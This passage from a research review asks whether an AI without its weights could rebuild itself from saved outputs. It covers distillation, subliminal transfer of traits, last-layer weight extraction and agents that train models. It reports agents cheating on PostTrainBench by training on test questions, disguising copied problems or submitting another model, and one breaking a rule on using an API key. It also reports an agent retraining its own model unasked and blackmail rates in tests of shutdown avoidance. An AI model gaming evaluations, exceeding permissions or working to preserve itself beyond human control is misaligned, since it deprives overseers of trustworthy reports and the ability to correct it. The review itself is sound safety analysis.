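L₀ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. The teacher's size and training data affect the predicted loss only through L_T. The formula predicted losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used to fit it.

A better teacher can produce a worse student because it affects the two terms in opposite directions. As L_T falls, the first term falls, but g rises because the teacher's predictions become harder for the student to reproduce. If an improved teacher lowers the first term by 0.1 and raises g by 0.15, the student's loss rises by 0.05. A larger student, or one trained on more data, can benefit from a stronger teacher before its loss starts to rise. Busbridge and colleagues attribute the effect to a difference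 between teacher and student in the ability to learn, and say that a difference in size is only one cause of it.

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result in reasoning models. The most capable teacher tested failed because its feedback on individual tokens no longer separated the student's correct attempts from incorrect ones.

Distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain amount of compute for training the student, and that amount is higher for larger students. With enough data, ordinary training always matches distillation. If someone also has to train the teacher and wants only one student, ordinary training is the better use of the compute.

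An AI that already exists meets the condition about the teacher. But to distill a student from the start of training, it would have to run its weights to compute its own probabilities over billions of tokens of general text. The law therefore has limited relevance to an AI left with only saved answers. It also predicts loss on web text, which is a rough guide to whether a student can finish a long piece of work.

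### Long tasks in 2026

An agent may take dozens of actions in a row, with later ones depending on the results of earlier ones. Kopiczko and colleagues tested whether a student model could learn such work from a closed teacher, GPT-5.6 Luna, whose reasoning they couldn't see. In AppWorld, an agent operates everyday applications for a user, and in SWE-bench Verified, it fixes reported faults in real software.

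The researchers recorded the teacher's actions and trained students on them, leaving the space for reasoning empty. During testing, the students wrote their own reasoning there. A second version of the training text also included the short summaries of Luna's reasoning that OpenAI supplies. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | AppWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
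| GPT-5.6 Luna (teacher) | 89.3 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, actions only | 35.1 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, actions and summaries | 48.2 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-32B before training | 11.5 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, actions only | 44.4 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, actions and summaries | 59.1 | 35.2 |

The AppWorld students were trained on only 270 recordings, covering 90 tasks. The SWE-bench students were trained on 2,970 successful recordings out of 4,000. Each SWE-bench student had a single training run, so the SWE-bench results are less certain.

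Hiding the teacher's reasoning offers only partial protection. In a parallel experiment with an open teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, the smaller student scored 17.9% on AppWorld when trained on actions alone and 34.5% when trained with real summaries of the teacher's reasoning. The student scored 29% when another copy of Qwen wrote explanations for the actions afterwards, without seeing the original reasoning. Luna, the stronger teacher, produced the stronger students.

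The smaller student scored 35.1% when trained on Luna's actions only, but 5.6% when the researchers left in the remarks Luna makes between actions. Raw logs would therefore need cleaning before use, though removing such remarks is easy. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes a related problem in which agent recordings often contain repeated or pointless steps that students also learn to copy. Filtering cut its own training set from 140,000 candidate tasks to 60,000.

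Even the best of these students is much less reliable than Luna. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, and Luna completed every task in 82% of them, compared with 34% for the larger student. The students were also trained separately for each environment, so the results don't show that one student could learn both kinds of work at once.

Long tasks can be hard even for systems designed for them. *KLong* (2026) presents an agent trained for extremely long tasks. The agent scored 62.8% on SWE-bench Verified but only 16.7% on Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of difficult command-line tasks. A version with ordinary fine-tuning scored 60.8% and 14.6%.

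### Whether the ability comes from the teacher

Distillation may produce these gains by transferring ability from teacher to student, or by drawing out ability the base model already had, which researchers call elicitation. If distillation mostly elicits ability, how well an AI could rebuild itself this way depends on the freely available base model, and almost any capable teacher would do. The AI's own outputs would be much more useful if distillation transfers ability.

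Muennighoff and colleagues favour elicitation as the explanation for their result. They suggest that the base model's general training already included large amounts of reasoning, and that the 1,000 examples merely activated the ability to reason. So few traces, nearly half of them wrong, seem unlikely to teach a model mathematics from scratch.

But more data from a strong teacher does seem to improve results. The paper lists another model, Bespoke-32B, that scored 63.3% on AIME after training on 17,000 examples, while DeepSeek's student of the same size scored 72.6% after training on 800,000. The teachers and starting models were not all the same, so the increase can't be attributed to the amount of data alone.

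A more direct test lets the base model try each problem many times. If distillation only makes existing skills more reliable, the base model should eventually solve whatever the student can. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) made this comparison with the 7-billion-parameter R1 student. The student solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested, while models trained by reinforcement learning solved only problems the base model could also solve. This is good evidence that distillation transfers new skills, although a few hundred attempts can't distinguish a skill the base model lacks from one it shows once in a hundred thousand attempts.

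*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) examined what a student model learns from its teacher. It compared DeepSeek's student with a second student trained only on R1's answers to questions that the base model could already sometimes get right. The second student learned R1's reasoning patterns and became more accurate on its first attempt, but it couldn't solve a wider range of problems. The paper concludes that DeepSeek's student could do so because it gained new knowledge. The comparison doesn't rule out that the sheer number of DeepSeek's examples, 800,000, also helped.

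Targeted teaching can also widen the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identified problems at the edge of a base model's ability, gave the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then used reinforcement learning to consolidate the new methods. This improved both the first-attempt score and the share of problems solved within 256 attempts for base models from three families.

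The strongest counter-evidence comes from training without a teacher. DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 47% on AIME, far below the distilled student. That suggested the base model couldn't reach the student's level by itself. However, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the same base model outperformed the distilled version when trained with DAPO, a later reinforcement learning method. DeepSeek's result was therefore partly due to the limits of its method. The base model could reach that level of mathematics without R1's answers, given enough practice on suitable problems.

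Both explanations seem partly right. Elicitation explains well why a small number of examples produces a large improvement, and transfer explains at least some of the further gain from larger or better-targeted sets. They also fit the failures of 2023, when the base models had less capability to elicit and the training text contained little that would teach them more.

### What students lose

Factual knowledge transfers poorly. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) reports how well models recalled the meanings of medical codes. DeepSeek's R1 got 77.8% right, while a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 of its answers got 37.5%. Alibaba's ordinary post-trained version of the same base model got 37.9%, so training on R1's answers gave no advantage on this test. This would be expected if models learn facts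 mainly in general training, because DeepSeek's examples were mostly mathematics and code. Epoch AI notes a similar weakness in OpenAI's smaller "mini" models, which often do worse on tasks that need a lot of knowledge.

Some of the missing facts were in the student's weights but hard for it to retrieve. Its score rose to 44.7% when Zhang and colleagues told it to work through the code system level by level, which R1 did without instruction. In 80% of the 40 wrong answers the researchers read, the student wrote words like "wait", as though reconsidering, but never really gave up its first guess.

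Other tests also suggest that students copy the form of reasoning more readily than its function. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared the length of models' reasoning with the time people took over the same tasks. The correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.53 for the students' base models and 0.34 for the students themselves. The students had learned to reason at length but had become worse at judging when a task needed it.

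In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025), researchers prevented models from writing words such as "wait". The distilled Qwen3 models lost more accuracy as problems got harder, while a model trained by reinforcement learning held steady. The distilled models were also smaller, which may explain part of the difference.

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on obscure facts, then tested it on unrelated, common facts that it had previously failed to recall. Training on supplied answers let it recall 1% of these, and training on a single batch of its own correct attempts let it recall 2.4%. When the model kept making new attempts as it improved, the figure rose to 9.6%, about the same as the 10.1% from full reinforcement learning. Most of the gain came from repeated practice at the model's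 current level, which training on supplied answers doesn't provide.

Saved outputs can't replace reinforcement learning, because the student model has to learn from its own attempts. Developers therefore often use distillation as a first stage. *SWE-Master* (2026) trained its coding agents on about 60,000 examples of long tasks and then put them through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek says that adding reinforcement learning could substantially improve the models it distilled from R1. An AI rebuilding itself from its outputs would probably need reinforcement learning too, along with many tasks whose results a program can check and the computing power for many thousands of attempts.

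## Experiments on recovering a model's character and weights from its outputs

A student model that matched R1 on every test of mathematics, science and coding would not necessarily be R1, because the two could differ on anything the tests left out, including which requests they would refuse. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two standards for a copy. A copy has "accuracy" if it performs as well as the original on some kind of task, and "fidelity" if it gives nearly the same output as the original on every input.

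A copy with identical weights is certain to have perfect fidelity, but a copy with different weights can have it too. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, reorders the numbers in the file without changing any outputs. For most purposes, a copy with perfect fidelity would be the same model even if its file were different.

A looser standard is that the rebuilt model has the same character as the original, meaning its preferences, values and habits of acting. A rebuilt model could keep this character while knowing less, and one that kept the original's skills could still behave quite differently. Character would matter more than mathematics scores to an AI trying to preserve its goals, but the students described so far were tested only on skill.

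### Preferences passed on through numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found, in *Subliminal Learning*, that a model's outputs can pass on its preferences even when the text seems unrelated to them. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the main experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They gave a teacher model a standing instruction to love a particular animal and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a properly formatted list and kept 10,000 examples. They then trained a student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on these lists. They trained a control student on numbers from a teacher with no instruction, and asked both students to name their favourite animal.

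The original study mainly used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which outsiders can no longer fine-tune, so later work relies on open-weight models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers when every training example and test question opened with Qwen's standard introduction ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud"). The rate reached 97.9% when the introduction called the model ChatGPT instead. Van der Weijden and colleagues also tested politicians. Their control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, compared with about 78% for the student of a teacher that favored Trump.

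The effect varied a lot. Ministral 8B showed almost none, and Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that preferred those animals. The preference was also very hard to detect in the numbers. A simple classifier trained to tell a biased teacher's numbers from the control's scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5.

In the original experiments, a teacher model's preference passed to a student model only when both had the same base. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4.1, whose induced preference for owls did not transfer to a student built on Qwen. This seriously limits an AI's ability to rebuild itself from saved outputs, because the base of a closed model is normally as secret as the finished version.

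### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains the restriction. Suppose a teacher and a student start from the same weights, and a small amount of training has moved the teacher away from them. If the student takes one sufficiently small training step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, that step can't point away from the teacher's weights and usually points partly towards them.

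Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the core of the argument. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be a matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output the student will see. For a small change, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by

δ = η JᵀJΔ,

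where η is a small positive step size and Jᵀ carries the difference in outputs back to the weights that affect them. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is then

Δ · δ = η ‖JΔ‖².

The right-hand side is a square multiplied by a positive number, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if, to a first approximation, the teacher's change didn't affect the outputs the student saw.

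A teacher model with two weights, a and b, shows how a preference carries over to its other outputs. Both weights start at zero. The model's score for a certain number is 3a + b, and its score for the word "owl" is a + b. Training the teacher to say "owl" moves both weights to 1, which also raises its number score to 4.

The student, whose a and b are still zero, trains only to match the teacher's number score of 4. Because a affects the number score three times as much as b does, one step might move the student to a = 0.6 and b = 0.2. Its number score would then be 2, halfway to the teacher's. Its owl score would rise from 0 to 0.8, although nothing in its training was about owls.

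A separately trained model might have the same number score, 3a + b, but an owl score of a − 3b. The same step would leave its owl score at 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Training on the numbers changes the same weights, but those weights relate differently to owls in this model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a similar account and adds that it would explain why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal.

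The theorem covers a single training step, but real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested a longer run with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The teacher was trained to read digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and was trained only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. It then correctly identified 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

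On 78% of the student's steps, the change that improved its match with the spare outputs also slightly improved its digit reading. The overlap was tiny, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (1 would mean identical directions). When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part of each step, the student learned the spare outputs as well as before, but its digit-reading accuracy fell to 10%. The tiny overlap, repeated over many steps, had been enough to teach it to read digits.

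Zhang and Chen found that transfer weakened once the teacher had moved too far from the starting point it shared with the student, because J changes as the teacher moves. Transfer also depended on which outputs the student saw. When they altered how a teacher classified clothes and trained a student only on the teacher's ordinary outputs for handwritten digits, small image-recognition networks of a standard design passed on almost none of the change. Post-training changes a leading model far more than giving it a fondness for owls does, so even an AI that had its own base model couldn't rely on the theorem to recover what post-training had changed.

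### Other models and other traits

A shared starting point helps but is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what teacher and student had in common, going back to the random weights from which general training began. They trained many students on number lists under different settings and counted those that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did. The table gives results for Pythia, a family of small research models. Its last row pairs Pythia with OLMo, a model of a different design.

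| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same random start, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different random start, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different random start and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different design | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row differs significantly from chance, but the gains between different models are mostly very small. The largest of these often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

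The gap between same-model and cross-model pairs largely disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. In that setting, Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. This is partly because the probabilities reveal the preference fairly directly. A teacher that prefers bears assigns slightly higher probabilities to animal words even in text that never mentions animals, and excluding those words from training sharply reduced the transfer.

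Ordinary prose may also carry traits between different models better than numbers do. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), traits can pass between different models when the teacher's answers cover a broad range of subjects. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites an experiment in which ordinary prose carried a trait between models of different designs. The researchers who ran that experiment suggested that the original cross-model attempts mostly failed partly because they used number lists. An AI's saved conversations would be much more like broad prose than lists of numbers, so they could probably pass on more than the failure between GPT-4.1 and Qwen suggests.

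Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Most of the experiments used LoRA, which saves compute by freezing a model's weights and training a small addition to them. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest when the addition was of moderate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no transfer from training all the weights in three models. But Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

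The acquired preference can also depend heavily on the prompt. When Nief and colleagues trained the student to prefer wolves with Qwen's standard introduction but left it out during testing, the student's rate of preferring wolves dropped from 50.4% to 12.9%. A preference that depends this much on one opening sentence is weak evidence that two models are the same.

Models can also pass on more complicated traits, at least between copies of the same model. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then trained a student on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number lists answered in French for 23.5% of prompts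 with women's names and for none with men's names.

They also steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

A new skill was harder to pass on. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated network, a task no model could have met before. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's and 27% for a simple linear formula fitted to the data. The student reached 38% only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each step. When it trained on text alone, it learned to answer in the right format but could not predict the network's outputs. In every experiment the student scored below its teacher, and all of the experiments tried to pass on a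 single planted trait rather than a whole character.

### Describing a character in text

An AI with a record of its outputs could train a new model on text that openly explains what the AI values and why, without relying on hidden signals. The best evidence on how well this works comes from Anthropic, whose constitution for Claude states how the model should act and why.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) continued a base model's general training on documents written by other models. Some discussed the constitution, and others were stories about AI systems behaving admirably. After a short stage of ordinary chat training, they tested the model in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Training on a large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't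 about blackmail.

Training on such text is cheap. One set of about 12,000 stories contains 30 million tokens. At the speed and rental price used earlier for R1's student, training a 32-billion-parameter model on the set once would take about four GPU-hours and cost about $14.

The quality of the text mattered more than the amount. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in dilemmas similar to those in three tests, average misbehaviour across the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. Training on 3 million tokens in which the model advised users on their own dilemmas worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the tests.

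Much of that efficiency came from the last step of preparing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. The trained model misbehaved 19% of the time without that step and about 1% with it. An AI that could still run would therefore have an advantage over one that had left only an archive, because it could write and revise training material about its own character.

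The effect also survived further training. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train several versions of a smaller Claude model to be harmless, and the versions that had first trained on constitution documents kept their lead. A rebuilt student would probably also need reinforcement learning that rewards only success at tasks, which would be a harder test of whether the character lasts.

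These experiments started with Anthropic's own models, so they don't show that the same documents would turn another company's base model into Claude. The new character was incomplete even in Anthropic's models. After training, a model's answers were closer to the constitution when it was asked what Claude thinks than when it was asked what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues found this gap even in Claude Opus 4.5 and took it to mean that the model had not fully adopted the character it could describe.

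Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. For example, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate there fell almost to zero. But according to Kutasov and colleagues, in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on those dilemmas. If a developer with full access to the weights gets such uneven results, an AI working from saved text could easily produce a model that sounded like the original in conversation but acted differently as an agent.

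The archive may also be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and a student can learn less of a model's thinking from the text when the model writes less of it down.

### Recovering the last layer

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered some of the original weights of commercial language models without training a student model. They calculated the weights using a property of the models' last layer.

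Before a language model chooses its next token, the earlier layers summarise the text so far as a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of that list is the model's hidden width. The last layer multiplies the hidden state, g, by a matrix of weights, W, to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W g.

A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. One version of Meta's LLaMA model, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden width of 8,192. Its 32,000 scores come from only 8,192 numbers, so they can vary in only 8,192 independent ways.

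The same thing happens in a model with four tokens and a hidden width of two. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts produce these results:

| Prompt | Hidden state (not visible) | Scores (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| C | (5, 0) | (5, 0, 5, 10) |

Someone who sees only the scores can notice that C's are exactly twice B's minus A's. The scores for any further prompt would also be a combination of A's and B's. Each prompt has four scores, but they vary in only two independent directions, so the hidden width must be two.

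Writing A's and B's scores as columns gives a matrix with rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). This matrix equals W times a 2 × 2 matrix, G, with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). The observer has found the last layer "up to a linear transformation", meaning that only G is still unknown.

It is impossible to work out G from the scores, because a last layer of WG and a hidden state of G⁻¹g would give WGG⁻¹g = Wg, the same scores as W and g. For prompt A, for example, the recovered matrix with a hidden state of (1, 0) gives the same scores as the real matrix with a hidden state of (1, 2).

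Real scores contain rounding errors, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the point at which additional prompts added only noise. Their estimate of the width was within one or two of the true value for five of the six open models they tested. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively used only 757 dimensions.

Some commercial services reported probabilities for the most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Together, these features revealed enough to reconstruct the full list of scores, which commercial services didn't show. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the method on five of its models.

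| Model | Hidden width | Cost to find the width | Cost to recover the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. It asked the researchers not to publish the two widths for GPT-3.5, and they deleted the weights they had recovered. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive. The paper suggested defences including adding noise to the scores and forbidding customers to adjust scores and view probabilities in the same request. An archive of finished text contains no scores, so an AI with only that archive could not have used this method even before the changes.

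The last layer is also a small part of a large model. In the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, it holds 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the total. The last layer can't produce text without the layers that compute the hidden state.

Those layers are much harder to recover because their calculations aren't linear. In the last layer, adding two hidden states adds their scores, so a few thousand examples determine everything except G. The earlier layers repeatedly rescale their values, apply nonlinear functions to them, and combine information from different words in proportions that depend on the words themselves. Even an observer who knew the exact final hidden state for many prompts could not use the same algebra to separate the contributions of dozens of such layers.

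Researchers have recovered whole networks from their outputs, but only small ones built from simple units. Their methods typically change an input very slightly and measure how the output changes. A language model's input can't be changed that slightly because it is a sequence of whole tokens, and its interface returns outputs with limited precision. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they saw "no obvious methodology" for recovering more than a single layer.

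## Experiments in which AI agents train models

Nobody knows how to calculate a large language model's inner layers from its outputs, so an AI without its weights would have to train a replacement. In the distillation experiments, people picked the base model and the examples, and restarted the runs that failed. An AI rebuilding itself without human help would have to do all of this as an agent.

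### An agent that retrained its own model

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, describes a coding agent that retrained the model it ran on, although nobody had asked it to train anything. The researchers ran two instances of an open-weight model from the same weights, one to power the agent and the other to power an application that the agent had to maintain.

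The application turned plain-language requests into commands in "kelp", a query language the researchers invented. At first it got none of the test queries right. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The agent could edit the application's code, but it also had training tools and the model's weights, and could deploy a new model.

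The agent traced the errors to the shared model, fine-tuned it (trained it further on a small set of examples) and replaced the old version. The application then ran on the new weights, and every later instance of the agent would too.

How often agents turned to fine-tuning depended strongly on the model and its environment. They were more likely to propose it when they had access to training tools and weights, and less likely when there was a clear fix in the application's code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code mentioned training, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

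Retraining changed more than the model's knowledge of kelp. In one test, the model learned sensitive information and could later reproduce it without access to the source. In another, retraining removed a refusal the model had previously learned. Both changes affected every service and agent that used the shared weights.

An agent trying to preserve its own character would face the same difficulty, since training for one purpose can change something else unnoticed. A small error in choosing the data may be enough. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, found that models became dishonest in unrelated areas when only 1% to 5% of their training data was flawed.

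Irregular's result is weak evidence that an agent would try to preserve itself, because fine-tuning was a sensible way to fix a model that didn't know kelp. It is stronger evidence that an agent may edit its own weights as it would any other file. This agent had access to its weights from the start, which agents running on closed models normally don't have.

### Post-training a base model in ten hours

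An AI that had lost its weights would more likely start from someone else's base model. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents can turn such a model into a useful one. Each agent received a small base model, one H100 GPU, internet access and ten hours, but no starter code or training data, and had to raise the model's score on a single test. The researchers paired each of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, with each of seven tests, for a total of 28 jobs.

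The rules forbade training on the test questions, altering the scoring program or submitting a different model. A second AI model checked each run for cheating, and any run it flagged received the untrained model's score.

The best agent in March 2026 was Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. The table gives average scores in per cent across the four base models. "Official version" means the same base model after its developer post-trained it.

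| Test | Untrained | Untrained, with examples in the prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
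| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Opus tripled the average score without training but reached less than half the official average. The tripling is less impressive than it looks because base models often fail these tests by putting their answers in the wrong format. A few examples in the prompt raise the average to 18.1% without any training.

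Opus's remaining lead of 5.1 points comes from one test. Rank and colleagues weight each test by

weight ∝ 1 / (official score − untrained score),

so a test counts for more when official post-training improves it less. Function calling gets about 7.5% of the total weight. Opus's models beat the prompted base models there by 74.2 points, which adds 74.2 × 0.075 ≈ 5.5 points to the average. On the other six tests together, they did slightly worse than untrained models with examples in the prompt.

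An agent could beat the developer when it had a narrow target. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version, but the agent was training for one test while Google was training a general assistant. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page describes the averaged score as reflecting "broad post-training competence". That is true of the agent, which has to handle 28 different jobs, but none of them produces a model that is good at everything, as a rebuilt AI would need to be.

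The ten-hour limit explains some of the shortfall, since official post-training can take thousands of GPU-hours, but it can't explain all of it. The s1 training run took about seven GPU-hours and nearly doubled a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME score, although that model was much larger than the ones the agents trained and had already been post-trained. Most agents also stopped well before their time ran out. Opus 4.5's results stopped improving after about five hours, and when Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often finished in under ten.

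In one run, for example, Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma-3-4B to write short programs. The agent found a public dataset, filtered out anything resembling the test questions and started training on 203,178 examples. Training timed out after nearly six hours, 38% complete. The agent cut the set to 20,000 examples, finished a training run, tracked down a missing configuration file that was stopping the model from loading, and measured a score of 28.7%. A last training run on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%, from zero before any training. The job took 104 steps and cost $4.62 in fees for Opus, plus at most $30 of GPU time.

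Agents varied their data and settings much more than their methods. All of them relied mainly on training the model to predict example answers. Only Claude agents added reinforcement learning, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3% of its jobs. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% by fixing formats, and think that going much further will probably require distillation, reinforcement learning or new methods. A rebuild from saved outputs would need those methods too.

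The benchmark also gives a rough measure of how much performance an agent loses when its model is replaced. In the Claude Code harness, Opus 4.5 averaged 17.1%, while Alibaba's Qwen3 Max averaged 7.4%. That was no better than the untrained base models, and many of Qwen3 Max's runs ended without a working model. An agent that moved to a weaker model could therefore keep all its notes and tools and still lose the ability to train a better model. Changing the harness can matter as much. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own harness and 7.7% in an open-source one.

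### Scores since March 2026

Agents improved quickly on this benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.6 reached 23.2% about six months later. The version of *PostTrainBench* for the 2026 ICML conference reports a score of 27.9% for the best agent, compared with the same 51.1% for official models. Much stronger models have come out since, so these scores are a better guide to the rate of progress than to what current agents can do.

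Researchers have also built agents specifically for post-training. *TrainExplorer* (2026) uses the same 28 jobs to compare several of these with general coding agents running on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One specialised system, AutoTrainess, gives the agent structured tools that incorporate human expertise in training models. A high score for such a system would partly reflect its designers' expertise, though an agent could take a copy of the tools along with its harness.

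These tests measure skills, but a rebuilt AI might also want a particular character. AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader* describes an informal attempt to train a model's character, in a project where agents built on different companies' models work together. The agents fine-tuned Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on only 22 examples, aiming for a leader that was calm, concise and good at building consensus. At first, the new leader narrated its own journey to self-awareness instead of speaking to the others. AI Village thinks the fine-tuning was probably not to blame, because the ordinary Kimi agent had shown milder signs of the same problem.

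### Cheating

In a later group of agents, the checking model flagged 23 runs for training on test material. Opus 4.6, the highest scorer, accounted for 12 of them, out of 84 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro had none and scored only 1.6 points lower.

Some of the cheating was crude. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times in its training data. In one case Opus 4.6 copied test problems and changed the names of the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5, after several failed training attempts, submitted the developer's finished model in place of its own.

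GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke a different rule. The researchers had given it an OpenAI API key to use only for scoring. Two and a half hours into one run, it wrote that it wasn't allowed to use the key to generate training data. At about the seventh hour, after repeated failures, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the model's context window.

Two of these violations would be ordinary steps in a real rebuild. An AI outside its developer's control would have no reason to start from a raw base model when it could download the official version, which averages 51.1% before the agent does any work. It could also train on a stronger model's answers. In these respects, the benchmark makes the task harder than it would be in practice.

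Training on the test questions, by contrast, would not help an AI trying to rebuild itself. It would raise the new model's score without improving the ability being tested, so an AI that relied on the score would overestimate the model.

### Changing a model without a training run

Agents can also alter a model by editing individual weights. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports that MIT researchers used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to edit Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small open-weight model. Astra changed about 0.016% of the weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, the set of competition problems used to test R1's students, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

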